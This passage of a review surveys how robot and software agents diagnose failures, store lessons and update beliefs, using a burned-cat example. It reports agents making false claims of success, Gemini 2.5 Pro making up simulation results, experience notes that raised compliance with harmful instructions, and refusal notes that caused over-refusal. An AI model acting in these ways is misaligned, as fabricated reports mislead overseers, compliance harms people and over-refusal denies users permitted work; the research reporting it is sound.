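DeepSeek was one of the weaker models in this test, but stronger ones also had trouble recovering. In 35 tasks, all six of the models compared had a failed interaction with a character before getting the first reply they needed. The software reported these failures, so the models didn't have to detect them. The best two, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5, went on to get a required reply in only 49% of these tasks. In one of its successes, Argon changed its plan after an error showed that it was too far from a woman to talk. It walked to a crosswalk stripe beside her and spoke to her from there. Astra gave up on the same task after several failed approaches.

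### Diagnosis from recordings

Researchers can also use a second model to explain what went wrong in a recording. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 recordings of a real two-armed robot and wrote 58,128 questions and answers about them for *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (CVPR 2026). People were operating the robot in most of the recordings. The questions cover whether the task failed, when the failure began, what type it was and how to correct it.

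Of the general models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall on these multiple-choice questions. It was right 93% of the time about whether the robot had failed, but only 48% about the key moment, 33% about the step where the failure began and 41% about the type of failure. The 93% is less impressive than it looks because about 87% of the recordings in the full collection show failures, so a model that always answered "failed" would score well. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

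Training on the dataset helped a great deal. A small model called ViFailback-8B scored between 91% and 93% on the questions about moment, step and type. At least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appeared in its training data, though in different recordings, so these scores mainly reflect performance on familiar tasks. A trial on a real robot, using three tasks absent from the dataset, is better evidence. A VLA succeeded in about 52% of attempts alone and 74% when ViFailback-8B watched and suggested corrections. Most of the dataset's failure types concern visible problems, such as a gripper in the wrong position, so a model may label a failure correctly but miss a hidden cause.

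The cause of a failure is easier to find when the robot has a signal of when the failure happened. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) tested models on failures of flying and wheeled robots. Asking a model every four seconds what might go wrong produced 30 to 40 possible hazards in a 40-second run with one real cause. When the system queried the model only after a disturbance, and only about that disturbance, the best model scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means it always ranked the true cause first. A failure detector could provide this signal, but only for failures it detects.

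The cause may also come well before the visible failure. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) traced 81 failed runs back to the earliest error that the robot never repaired. The three reviewers could inspect the simulator's exact record of every object, which the robot couldn't see. They all agreed on 26 of a sample of 30 runs. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) uses a similar rule, and when there are two causes, it picks the earlier one that would have been enough by itself. Naming one cause per failure simplifies the statistics, but it can mislead a robot. In the door experiment, fixing only one of two causes almost never worked.

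A model may even contain the right information and still give the wrong answer. Bonin and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL 8B two images from each failed attempt at the door. A simple classifier used the model's internal numbers to identify the late hand with almost perfect accuracy. The accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from no better than chance to nearly perfect, depending on how the researchers worded the question.

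### Making the agent test its explanation

Xie and colleagues turned their findings into LEAF-Lite, a short set of instructions for the model with three main rules:

1. Before doing anything hard to undo, make a small, reversible test of the assumption behind it.
2. After each completed step, check all the earlier steps again, and check every goal before claiming success.
3. After a failure, write down the facts and change at least one decisive choice, such as which object to use or which end to grasp. Changing only the speed, the force or a small offset doesn't count.

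With these instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90.0% of the instances within three attempts, up from 75.0%. It repaired more of the steps it had undone (60% instead of 25%), made fewer false claims of success (14% instead of 22%) and used about 30% less text. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks, although the instructions don't mention any particular task or object. RPent, an older system that already required a different choice after each failure, reached 84.2%.

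First-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, or six more of the 120 instances, so the rules helped mostly after a first attempt had failed. That is much less acceptable when a failure burns a cat than when it leaves two cubes on a lid and the scene resets.

Only the first rule could prevent a first injury. Before leaving hot oil near the edge of a counter, a robot could put an empty, cold pan there and nudge it. This would show how easily the pan tips, without hurting anyone, but the robot would first have to suspect that something might knock the pan.

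## Changing behaviour after a mistake

Even if the robot correctly concludes that the pan tipped because it stood too near the edge of the counter, that conclusion is at first only text in the record of one episode. The next dinner may start without that record. In the LEAF benchmark, agents solved more tasks on a retry when they kept the history of earlier attempts, but a household robot can't reread the records of every dinner it has cooked. It needs a shorter lesson, stored somewhere that will affect what it does next time. Researchers have tried storing such lessons in text files, program code, the network's own parameters and maps of the robot's surroundings.

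### Notes and rules

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early form of lesson memory. When a language model fails at a task, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software saves this text and adds it to the model's input before the next attempt. One failure can therefore change the model's behaviour straight away, without training.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process after a real collision. A general coding model controlled several robots by writing programs for them. The model's network never changes, but it keeps a folder of programs, notes and tested skills for later sessions. One robot, the RB-Y1, turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked every move of the base for obstacles anywhere on the floor that the base would pass over. This rule is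 more useful than a note to avoid that cabinet, because it covers any obstacle the robot knows about.

In another incident, the RB-Y1 squatted to lift a bucket, overloaded its wrist and stopped. An operator corrected it by having it stand up before lifting, and the agent kept this as a rule. In a third, a robot arm hit a camera with its elbow, and the agent afterwards used only natural postures that kept the arm away from the cameras. These are single incidents, so they show that an agent can turn a collision into a lasting rule, but not how often this happens.

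A rule in program code runs on every move, whereas a written note works only if the software finds it and the model acts on it. Code is also fast. Huang and colleagues' agent needed 72 minutes of computation to put a banana in an air fryer for the first time, while the program it wrote afterwards needed 18 seconds. But a rule protects only the programs that include it, so a new skill written from scratch could repeat the old mistake.

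Notes can also accumulate until they are too long for a model to read at once. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of memory on 165 research tasks for software agents. The full records of the failures and the agent's reflections were more than ten times too long. A shared file of condensed lessons fit, but it helped less than storing the lessons in the network.

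Another way to keep the file manageable is to track which notes help. *Experience-Guided Behavior Adaptation for Large Language Models* describes a system that keeps a probability distribution over how effective each note is. To choose notes, it draws a random value from each distribution and favours the highest draws, so it still tries notes whose effectiveness is uncertain. The system corrected up to 69.5% of earlier mistakes on language-model benchmarks. This works well when each attempt gives a clear result. But a note about cats and hot pans prevents a rare injury, so on most evenings it would appear to make no difference, and a system like this might gradually stop using it.

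### Small additions to the network

Kansal and colleagues' own method, Self-Direction, stores each lesson in a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. After a failure, the agent reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of an instruction and the right response. The software then trains an adapter on these examples. If W is one of the network's tables of parameters, the adapter changes it to

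W + BA,

where A and B are narrow tables with far fewer entries than W. Training changes only B, which starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. Each adapter adds about 0.02% to the number of parameters and takes about a minute and a half to train on a powerful chip, not counting the time to write the examples. When the agent later fails a similar task, the software compares the task descriptions and loads the adapter that matches best.

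The tests used software tasks, such as web research and office workflows, rather than robots. The agent returned three times to 185 tasks it had failed, with up to two attempts on each visit. Of the repairs that worked on the first visit, 67.3% still worked on both later visits, compared with 42.9% when the base agent simply retried.

These percentages count only tasks that the agent solved on the first visit. Of the 185 tasks, Self-Direction solved 52 on the first visit and 35 on all three, while the base agent solved 42 and 18. The adapters therefore nearly doubled the number of tasks solved on all three visits, but the agent still failed about four in five tasks at least once.

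The agent did worse with an adapter that didn't match the task than with no adapter. Self-Direction limits this risk by giving every task to the unchanged network first and loading an adapter only if that attempt fails. For a software agent, this wastes one attempt, but a robot with the same design would put the pan near the edge again before it loaded the adapter. To avoid repeating the mistake, the robot would have to load the adapter before its first attempt, and then a badly chosen adapter could spoil a task it already does well.

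### Retraining on failed runs

A VLA learns mostly by imitation, so training it on failed runs in the usual way would teach it to repeat them. Making the failed movements less likely isn't enough, because the policy could still produce many other wrong ones.

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, deal with this by pairing each failed movement with a better one. Their robot learns between attempts at the same task. After a failure, it leaves the scene as it is and returns its arm to the starting position. A value function V, which the researchers trained beforehand, estimates how promising each state s is. For each short sequence of H movements starting at time t, the software computes

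ΔV = V(s at time t + H) − V(s at time t).

The sequences with the largest drops are the likeliest causes of the failure. In one run, they were the movements in which the gripper pushed a can away instead of grasping it. For each such sequence, the policy proposes alternatives that are moderately different, and a second value estimate picks the best of them. The software then trains the policy on pairs of a failed sequence a⁻ and a preferred sequence a⁺ by minimising

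−log σ(β × [ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)]).

Here ℓ(a) measures how badly the policy reconstructs the movements a after the software adds random noise to them, so it is low for movements the policy is likely to choose. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred sequence becomes more likely relative to the failed one. After ten updates, which take a few seconds, the robot tries again with small random variations in its movements.

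Most of the improvement came from trying again. In two sets of simulated tests with up to five attempts, plain retrying raised average success from 47.0% to 59.1% and from 52.2% to 64.9%. FAR reached 63.4% and 70.9%, only about four to six percentage points more than plain retrying. Success rates varied by several points between repetitions of the experiment, so the exact size of this gain is uncertain.

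FAR did better when its training included preferred movements as well as failed ones. Across six simulated settings, it averaged 74.9%, compared with 68.3% for plain retrying, which involves no learning. When the researchers trained the policy only against failed movements, the average fell to 61.3%, lower than plain retrying.

FAR relies on outside feedback to detect that an attempt failed. It also needs V to fall at the right moment, but V would probably rise as the robot moved the pan off the hob, because that was the robot's task.

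Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, put the failures in a separate part of the network. Their method, AFIL, gives a VLA two action generators that share the same image and language processing. One trains only on successful runs, and the other only on failed runs, which the researchers collected from a VLA's own attempts. In the basic version, the software adds random noise ε to a recorded movement, and each generator learns to estimate that noise by minimising the average of

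‖ε − ε̂‖²,

where ε̂ is its estimate. The failure generator therefore becomes good at producing failures. (The VLA in the experiments learns the direction from noise to movement instead, but AFIL uses it in the same way.)

When the robot acts, it starts from random noise and refines it into a movement step by step. At each step, AFIL combines the estimates of the success generator, ε̂ₛ, and the failure generator, ε̂_f, as

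ε̂ₛ − λ × ε̂_f, with λ = α × [1 − cos(ε̂ₛ, ε̂_f)].

When the two estimates point in the same direction, their cosine is 1, so λ is zero and the failures have no influence. This is useful because successful and failed runs often begin the same way, with the arm reaching for the same object. As the estimates diverge, λ grows, which steers the robot away from the failure.

In simulation, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained only on successes put a can and a banana on a plate in 39.3% of runs. Adding failed runs that a motion planner had corrected raised this to 56.0%, and AFIL raised it to 71.3%. Across five tasks, AFIL's success rates were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than those from training with the corrected runs. However, too much avoidance reduced success. Raising α, which controls the strength of avoidance, from 1 to 5 lowered success at stacking cubes from 84.7% to 76.0%,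 slightly below the result without AFIL. The method also trained on 1,500 failed runs, so it suits common mistakes better than rare injuries.

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses good and bad actions in the same training set. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe it, robots carry out a task while people label each run as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. Every time step costs one point, and a failed run costs a large penalty at the end. A value function V learns to predict the points still to come. The software then computes the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went than expected:

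advantage = points over the next N steps + V(after N steps) − V(now).

An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and any other gets "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The VLA trains on all the actions by minimising

−log π(a | o) − α × log π(a | o, I),

where π is the probability the policy gives to action a, o stands for the camera images and instruction, and I is the label. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive label. The bad actions stay in the training data, but the policy has learned to associate them with the other label.

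RECAP more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could correct one particular mistake. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The researchers call this relatively little data, which is fair for folding a T-shirt, but nobody could let a robot practise 1,200 times at a task where mistakes could cause injury, such as handling hot oil near a cat.

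If nobody reports the burn, the run will count as a success here too. Even if the owner reports it and the company marks the run as a failure, one run among thousands may change the policy very little.

Retraining can also make a policy worse at what it already does well. When the robots learned to assemble boxes, they finished fewer per hour after the first round of RECAP, then about twice as many after the second. To keep the policy from drifting over several rounds, Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pre-trained network and use all the data collected so far.

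### Hazard maps

A robot can also attach a lesson to a place or an object. Section by section of its route, it compares where it meant to go with where it went, and *Don't Fool Me Twice* describes how it can turn a disturbance into a map. Once a vision-language model has named the likely cause, such as a fan, the software marks the fan on a 3D map made of small cubes. It then estimates the disturbance at any point x as

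f(x) = A × Σⱼ exp[−½ Q(x − cⱼ)] + b.

The points cⱼ are the centres of the cubes that the fan occupies, and Q grows with the square of the distance from them. A is the strength of the disturbance and b is the background level. The software chooses A, b and the rate at which the effect fades with distance so that the formula fits the drift the robot measured as it passed the fan. It saves the result with a description of the fan's appearance, so the robot can avoid the next fan before the air pushes it. Where the formula predicts a strong effect but the robot has few measurements, the software treats the estimate as uncertain and plans more cautiously.

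The simulated hazards were fans, vents and windows that pushed a drone off course. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) applies a related idea to terrain. The robot's body sensors measure how difficult the ground is to cross, and a network learns to predict this from the ground's appearance. The software also keeps a small, varied set of old examples so that training on new terrain doesn't erase what the network learned earlier.

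Even a simple record of past collisions can help a robot avoid repeating them. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. After an agent bumped into something, the same forward move from the same position almost always failed again. A record of these blocked moves identified 82.3% to 99.3% of the forward steps that ended in a collision, depending on the agent. Most collisions were repeats that the agent could have avoided by remembering the first one. Predicting the first collision required depth measurements.

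A hazard map would do little to protect the cat. Mapping a hazard begins with a disturbance to the robot's own movement, and the burn didn't cause one. The pan and the cat also move around the kitchen, so there is no fixed place for the robot to avoid.

### Which kind of lesson to use

| Where the lesson is | How soon it can work | How long it lasts | Can people read and edit it? | Effect on other skills |
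|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and code | After one failure | While the robot keeps and uses the file | Yes | Leaves the network unchanged, but irrelevant notes can mislead it |
| Adapter | Minutes after one failure | Until the company changes the model | They can delete it but not read it | Harmful if the software loads the wrong one |
| Retrained network | Seconds with FAR, or many runs with RECAP | Until later training changes it | No, they can only test the behaviour | Can change skills that already worked |
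| Hazard map | After one encounter | While the surroundings stay similar | Yes, if the software labels the hazards | Mostly limited to where the robot goes |

Editable lessons are especially useful when the diagnosis may be wrong. If the robot writes "do not fry fish", the owner can change this to "keep hot pans away from the edge". If the company has instead trained the wrong lesson into a network, someone would have to notice the mistake in the robot's behaviour and then retrain the network.

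A company can combine methods. The robot could save a note on the evening of the accident, and engineers could use the same note for retraining later. Kansal and colleagues point out that text can be stored until computing power is available and can be used with a different model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained for.

### When experience makes an agent less careful

Saved lessons can also make an agent less safe, even if each lesson is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up notes from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful instructions that they should refuse. They tested seven models and kept each model's network unchanged throughout.

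Every model carried out more of the harmful instructions after it gained experience. In a simulated household, the share rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o, from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The share also rose for all seven models in two tests of web agents. In longer tests, in which the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the share rose early and never returned to its starting level.

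The content of the notes seems to have made the models' behaviour worse. Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer input alone could have distracted the models from their safety instructions by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In the household test, DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 24.5% of the harmful instructions before it had any notes, 32.3% with notes and 24.5% with the extra text. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, such as how to light something, and gave no guidance on when to stop. GPT-4o behaved even worse when more of these notes were retrieved at once.

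Adding notes about earlier refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused harmless requests more often. A household robot that had burned the cat could overreact in the same way by refusing to fry anything.

These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may resist the effect better. The study also measured obedience to harmful instructions, whereas the robot burned the cat without being told to. But the same imbalance could easily arise in a kitchen. The agents in the study retrieved three notes at each step. After a year, a robot might have hundreds of notes about successful dinners and one about the burned cat. If its software picks the three that best match "fry fish for four people", all three could be about successful dinners.

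## When evidence fails to change what the agent believes

Even if the robot finds and reads the note about the burned cat before it next fries fish, it may still leave the pan near the edge, because one burn was too little evidence to change its belief. An agent's belief here means the probability it gives to a hypothesis or, if it never states a probability, whatever its answers and actions imply.

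In the odds form of Bayes' rule, used earlier to compare two explanations, each burn multiplies the odds of the first explanation by how much more likely the burn is under the first than under the second. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1 to 999 that leaving a pan near the edge is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the cat gets burned at one in 20 dinners when the pan is left there. If it isn't, the cat still gets burned at one in 400 dinners, perhaps by walking across the hob. Each burn is therefore 20 times more likely if the pan's position is dangerous.

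| Burns so far | Odds that the position is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20 to 999 | 2% |
| 2 | 400 to 999 | 29% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 999 | 89% |

If the robot waits to move the pan until it believes the position is probably to blame, the cat will be burned twice more after the first burn, even though the robot's arithmetic is correct. The earlier calculation reached 96% after a single burn because that robot began at 5% and believed burns almost never had another cause.

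The table also leaves out uneventful dinners. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.9975, or about 0.95, which slowly lowers the robot's belief that there is a problem. With 19 uneventful dinners before each burn, that belief would be only 33% after the third burn and would need a fourth to pass 50%.

Even an extremely confident robot changes its mind fairly quickly, because each burn multiplies the odds by 20. Ignoring the uneventful dinners, a robot that began at one in a billion would pass 50% at the seventh burn. A prior of exactly zero never changes, since zero times 20 is still zero. Few engineers would enter a zero on purpose, but software that picks the cause of an accident from a fixed list in effect assigns zero to every cause not on the list. If the pan's position isn't listed, the robot can't identify it as the cause, however many burns occur.

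### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent whose list leaves out the truth may still become very sure of something. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), an economics paper, calls an agent's model correctly specified if one of its hypotheses gives the right probabilities for every action the agent can take. Otherwise the model is misspecified. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where beliefs go in that case. As evidence accumulates, they concentrate on whichever hypotheses have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

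D = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)],

where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y and Q(y) is the probability under the hypothesis. D is zero only if the hypothesis gets every probability right, so the agent ends up with the least bad explanation it has.

Suppose a robot's camera sits slightly crooked after a knock. The robot therefore puts cups 3 cm nearer the edge of a shelf than it intends, and 5% of them fall. It takes the camera for granted and considers only two explanations: a clean shelf, from which it expects 2% of cups to fall, and a greasy one, from which it expects 6%. D is about 0.0163 for the clean shelf and 0.0009 for the greasy one. After n cups, the logarithm of the odds in favour of grease will have grown by about

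n × (0.0163 − 0.0009).

If the robot began with even odds that the shelf was greasy, it is about 99.95% sure of this after 500 cups and 25 breakages, even though the shelf is clean. It scrubs the shelf, and when the cups keep falling, it concludes that the scrubbing didn't work.

Comparing predictions with results wouldn't expose the mistake. If the shelf is greasy, 30 of 500 cups should break, and a difference of five from that number could easily be due to chance. The robot could touch the shelf's edge with its gripper and compare that position with the one in the camera image, but it would first have to treat the camera as a possible source of error.

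A richer set of hypotheses helps only if it includes the truth or something close to it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a result like Berk's for sets of hypotheses that no finite list of parameters can describe. When several wrong hypotheses fit equally well, the agent's beliefs may never settle into a fixed division among them, as in an example Berk gave.

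A robot also influences its own evidence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the theory to agents that act while they learn, and there the best-fitting wrong hypothesis depends on what the agent has been doing. If the robot moves the cups to a deeper shelf, fewer will fall, which it could take as proof that the old shelf was greasy. (Some false beliefs last because the agent never tests them, which is a problem of exploration.)

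### Evidence that the agent sees but does not use

Neural networks don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so they can also keep a belief that the evidence should have changed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied language models doing household tasks in text simulations. An agent might read that there was a knife on the table and then reason that it still needed to find a knife.

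The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question to the record and comparing how strongly the model favoured each answer. The agents had no strong belief before the relevant action, but after acting, and before seeing the result, they became confident of something false. The result moved them slightly towards the truth, but on average they stayed on the wrong side. When the researchers added a description of the true situation, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded more often. The description may have contained more information than the original observation, which could explain part of the improvement.

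Wang and colleagues' remedy has the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and revise a written summary of its beliefs. It improved a small model's performance by up to 31.6 percentage points on one set of tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained only 0.7 to 3.1 points when it already reasoned before each action, so the method may add little for the strongest models.

Models find it harder to revise their beliefs from images than from text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, let models explore simulated rooms, then secretly moved or turned four objects and sent the models back to find the changes. When the models received written descriptions, GPT-5.2 kept an object's old facing direction in 5.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 7.9%. With images, the figures were 68.9% and 51.1%. Much of this difference probably comes from poor vision rather than from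 holding on to old beliefs. The models were right about the direction of newly seen objects only 34% and 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The effect on a robot is much the same either way, because a change it can't see clearly won't correct its belief.

A model can keep a conclusion even after identifying evidence against it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which new facts can overturn an earlier answer, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly labeled a new fact as weakening a conclusion, then affirmed the conclusion in the same reply. Letting a model reason at length suppressed the bias. The LEAF agents that repeated a choice right after it failed were probably making a related mistake, although many had also misread the cause of the failure.

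### Networks that stop learning

Notes don't change the network itself. Companies usually freeze a language model's parameters, or weights, before releasing it (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). If the software later drops the note about the cat, a network with frozen weights will behave as it did before the accident.

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, which is its ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

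Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the loss with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of new photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and with some training settings it did worse.

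They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. With a standard training method, the ant walked well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive. The researchers largely prevented this decline by penalising large weights and continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units.

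Those networks were small, and later work suggests that size delays the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, giving each language 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) at a time. At intervals, they copied the model and measured how efficiently the copy learned Vietnamese. Models with 5 million to 314 million parameters all eventually got worse at this. The decline began after about

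T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a little under 80%. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though the second model is 22 times larger than any the researchers tested. Mixing the languages together didn't prevent the loss in the three smallest models.

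The first prediction fits separate evidence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that this damage is worst when the new task is unlike the original training. Learning from an unusual accident might be such a task. But the decline in the Vietnamese test was small, so those models still learned, though less efficiently.

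The evidence from robots is more mixed. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that noisy sensors and loss of plasticity made each other worse when simulated robots learned difficult movements. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) describes a real robot whose apparent loss of plasticity had another explanation. After learning to turn one jar lid anticlockwise, the robot was trained to turn another clockwise and failed. When the researchers first turned the lid 15 to 20 degrees clockwise, the robot finished the job. It had learned the new movement, but at the starting position it still made the old one. A method that stores more examples of such conflicts reduced the wrong turn to 3 attempts in 20.

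A robot with this problem may have learned to keep pans away from the edge and still begin with the old movement. By contrast, a robot that repeats a mistake the week after an accident has probably not lost plasticity, because in most of the experiments the loss appeared only after very long training. Frozen weights or a missing note are more likely causes. Companies can limit the loss by starting each round of retraining from an earlier copy of the network, as Physical Intelligence does with RECAP.

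### Would a capable agent have better beliefs?

Defenders of the hopeful view can answer that stubborn beliefs are a weakness of poor reasoners. A capable agent would revise its beliefs correctly and keep them well calibrated, so that things it considered 80% likely would happen 80% of the time.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable language models follow Bayes' rule more closely. But *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that when older models were shown coin flips, small models revised their estimates too little and large ones often revised them too much. However, reasoning and tools seem to remove most of the error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, the models gave the right protein a probability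 at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian calculation did. With reasoning, the best open model matched the calculation. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, and came close to the exact answer when it could.

Given these results, arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a strong model. But the protein test supplied the full list of hypotheses, their prior probabilities and the chance of each result. After a cat is burned, a robot has to come up with all of these itself. Correct updating can't add the pan's position to a list that omits it, and it will raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 2%, as in the table.

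A model's beliefs may also vary from one call to the next. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the probabilities usually contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked within one conversation, Gemini's probabilities contradicted one another in only 10%. A robot that starts a new conversation every evening may need to write down its estimate of the danger.

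Calibration is harder to establish for rare harms than for ordinary tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robot policies' confidence did not match their success rates, and proposed two lightweight corrections, one of which averages the confidence over several wordings of the instruction. Such corrections may work well for everyday success and failure, but calibration is an average over all the cases in which an agent reports the same confidence, so it can hide overconfidence in a few dangerous ones.

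Suppose a robot estimates that each of 100,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 100 of them do, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated overall. But 200 of those actions might involve leaving a pan near an edge in a home with a cat, where the true risk is 5%. Those 200 would cause about 10 of the harms, and the robot would have underestimated their danger 50-fold. Engineers could check such cases separately, but they would have to know which cases to separate and collect a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an action causes harm less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 trials without any harm.

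Even perfect calibration wouldn't prevent the repeated burns in the first example. If only one in 1,000 such suspicions is true, the robot is right to put the probability at 2% after one burn, but it will still be wrong about the few homes where the pan's position is dangerous.

A better defense of the hopeful view is that a robot can change a habit without first concluding that it's probably harmful. If the robot gives a 2% chance that leaving the pan near the edge is harmful, the habit adds roughly one expected burn per 1,100 dinners. Moving the pan back takes a second or two, so a robot whose objective counts the cat's injury should do it after the first burn. The choice is harder when the precaution is more burdensome, such as never frying anything while the cat is at home.

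## Whether a lesson carries over to new situations

Suppose the company copies the robot's lesson from the burned cat to a robot in another home. This family has a toddler instead of a cat, and its robot is about to put a kettle of boiling water on a low table. Whether the second robot recognizes the danger to the toddler depends on what the first robot learned.

### Narrow, broad and misdirected lessons

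A lesson can be too narrow. "Keep this frying pan away from the edge of this counter" would have prevented the burn, but it doesn't cover the kettle or the table. A lesson can also be too broad, like "never touch pans", which would have prevented the burn but would also rule out most cooking. Or it can be about the wrong thing, like a rule against frying fish.

| Lesson | Would it have prevented the burn? | Does it keep the kettle away from the toddler? | What it costs |
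|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this pan away from the edge of this counter | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Never touch pans | Yes | No | Most cooked dinners |
| Don't fry fish | Probably | No | Fried fish |
| Keep hot things where children and animals can't reach them or knock them over | Yes | Yes | A little time |

One accident can't show which rule is right, so the rule the robot picks depends mostly on what it learned beforehand. This favours an agent-as-policy robot, whose model was trained on text saying that boiling water burns skin and may well write the last rule unprompted. When engineers retrain a VLA on the accident, they give it only some images of one pan on one counter.

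*Reflect After Failure* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that answer spatial questions by exploring simulated houses. Very specific knowledge transfers poorly, while very general knowledge lacks the detail an agent needs in order to act. The paper's agent stores strategies without coordinates or answers, and it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 57% to 69% on the same 208 episodes it had practised on. For unseen episodes, the paper gives three examples in which a stored strategy led to the right answer and an agent without memory got it wrong, which shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

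### Recovering from a failure and predicting it

A robot may learn how to recover from a failure without learning when to expect it. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to fetch a hammer from a closed drawer. The robot learned by trial and error to open the drawer and continue. A method that stored only this recovery skill succeeded in 68% of tasks like those in training, but in only 1% of held-out tasks with the objects' positions swapped. In another simulation, of a robot carrying cargo over ice and mud, the figures were 71% and 0%.

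The researchers' own method, ReSYNC, also learns a concept that the robot uses to recognize when it needs the skill. It succeeded in 95% of the familiar drawer tasks and 96% of the held-out ones. The right concept here is that the drawer is open, but every training episode also fits a narrower one, that the hammer is in an open drawer, which is useless when the robot has to put something else away. To separate the two, the software created extra scenes, including some in which the drawer was open but empty. Without the extra scenes, performance after the first stage of training was 10 to 36 percentage points lower across the four simulated settings.

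Having the concept also changes when the robot acts. In a test with a real arm, a toy brick started stuck in the corner of a box, and the robot had to free it before fitting it onto a tower. With only the recovery skill, the robot waited until the fitting had failed, when it was too late to rescue the task. With ReSYNC, it freed the brick before trying to fit it.

To learn the right concept from the burn, the robot would need scenes in which the fish and the pan's position vary separately, and others with a kettle in place of the pan. A simulator could provide these scenes if it modelled cats and hot oil well enough. But ReSYNC also assumes that the robot can tell when it has failed and which object caused the failure, and people design the sequence of tasks that makes it fail. After a real accident, the robot would have to do much of this by itself.

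### What limits the error in a new home

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how badly a rule can do in a setting it did not come from. Let h be a rule that labels every place for a pan as safe or dangerous, and let its error be the share of cases it labels wrongly. Then

error of h in the new setting ≤ error of h in the old setting + ½d + λ.

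The term ½d measures the distance between the settings. Two rules the robot could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings that any single rule can achieve.

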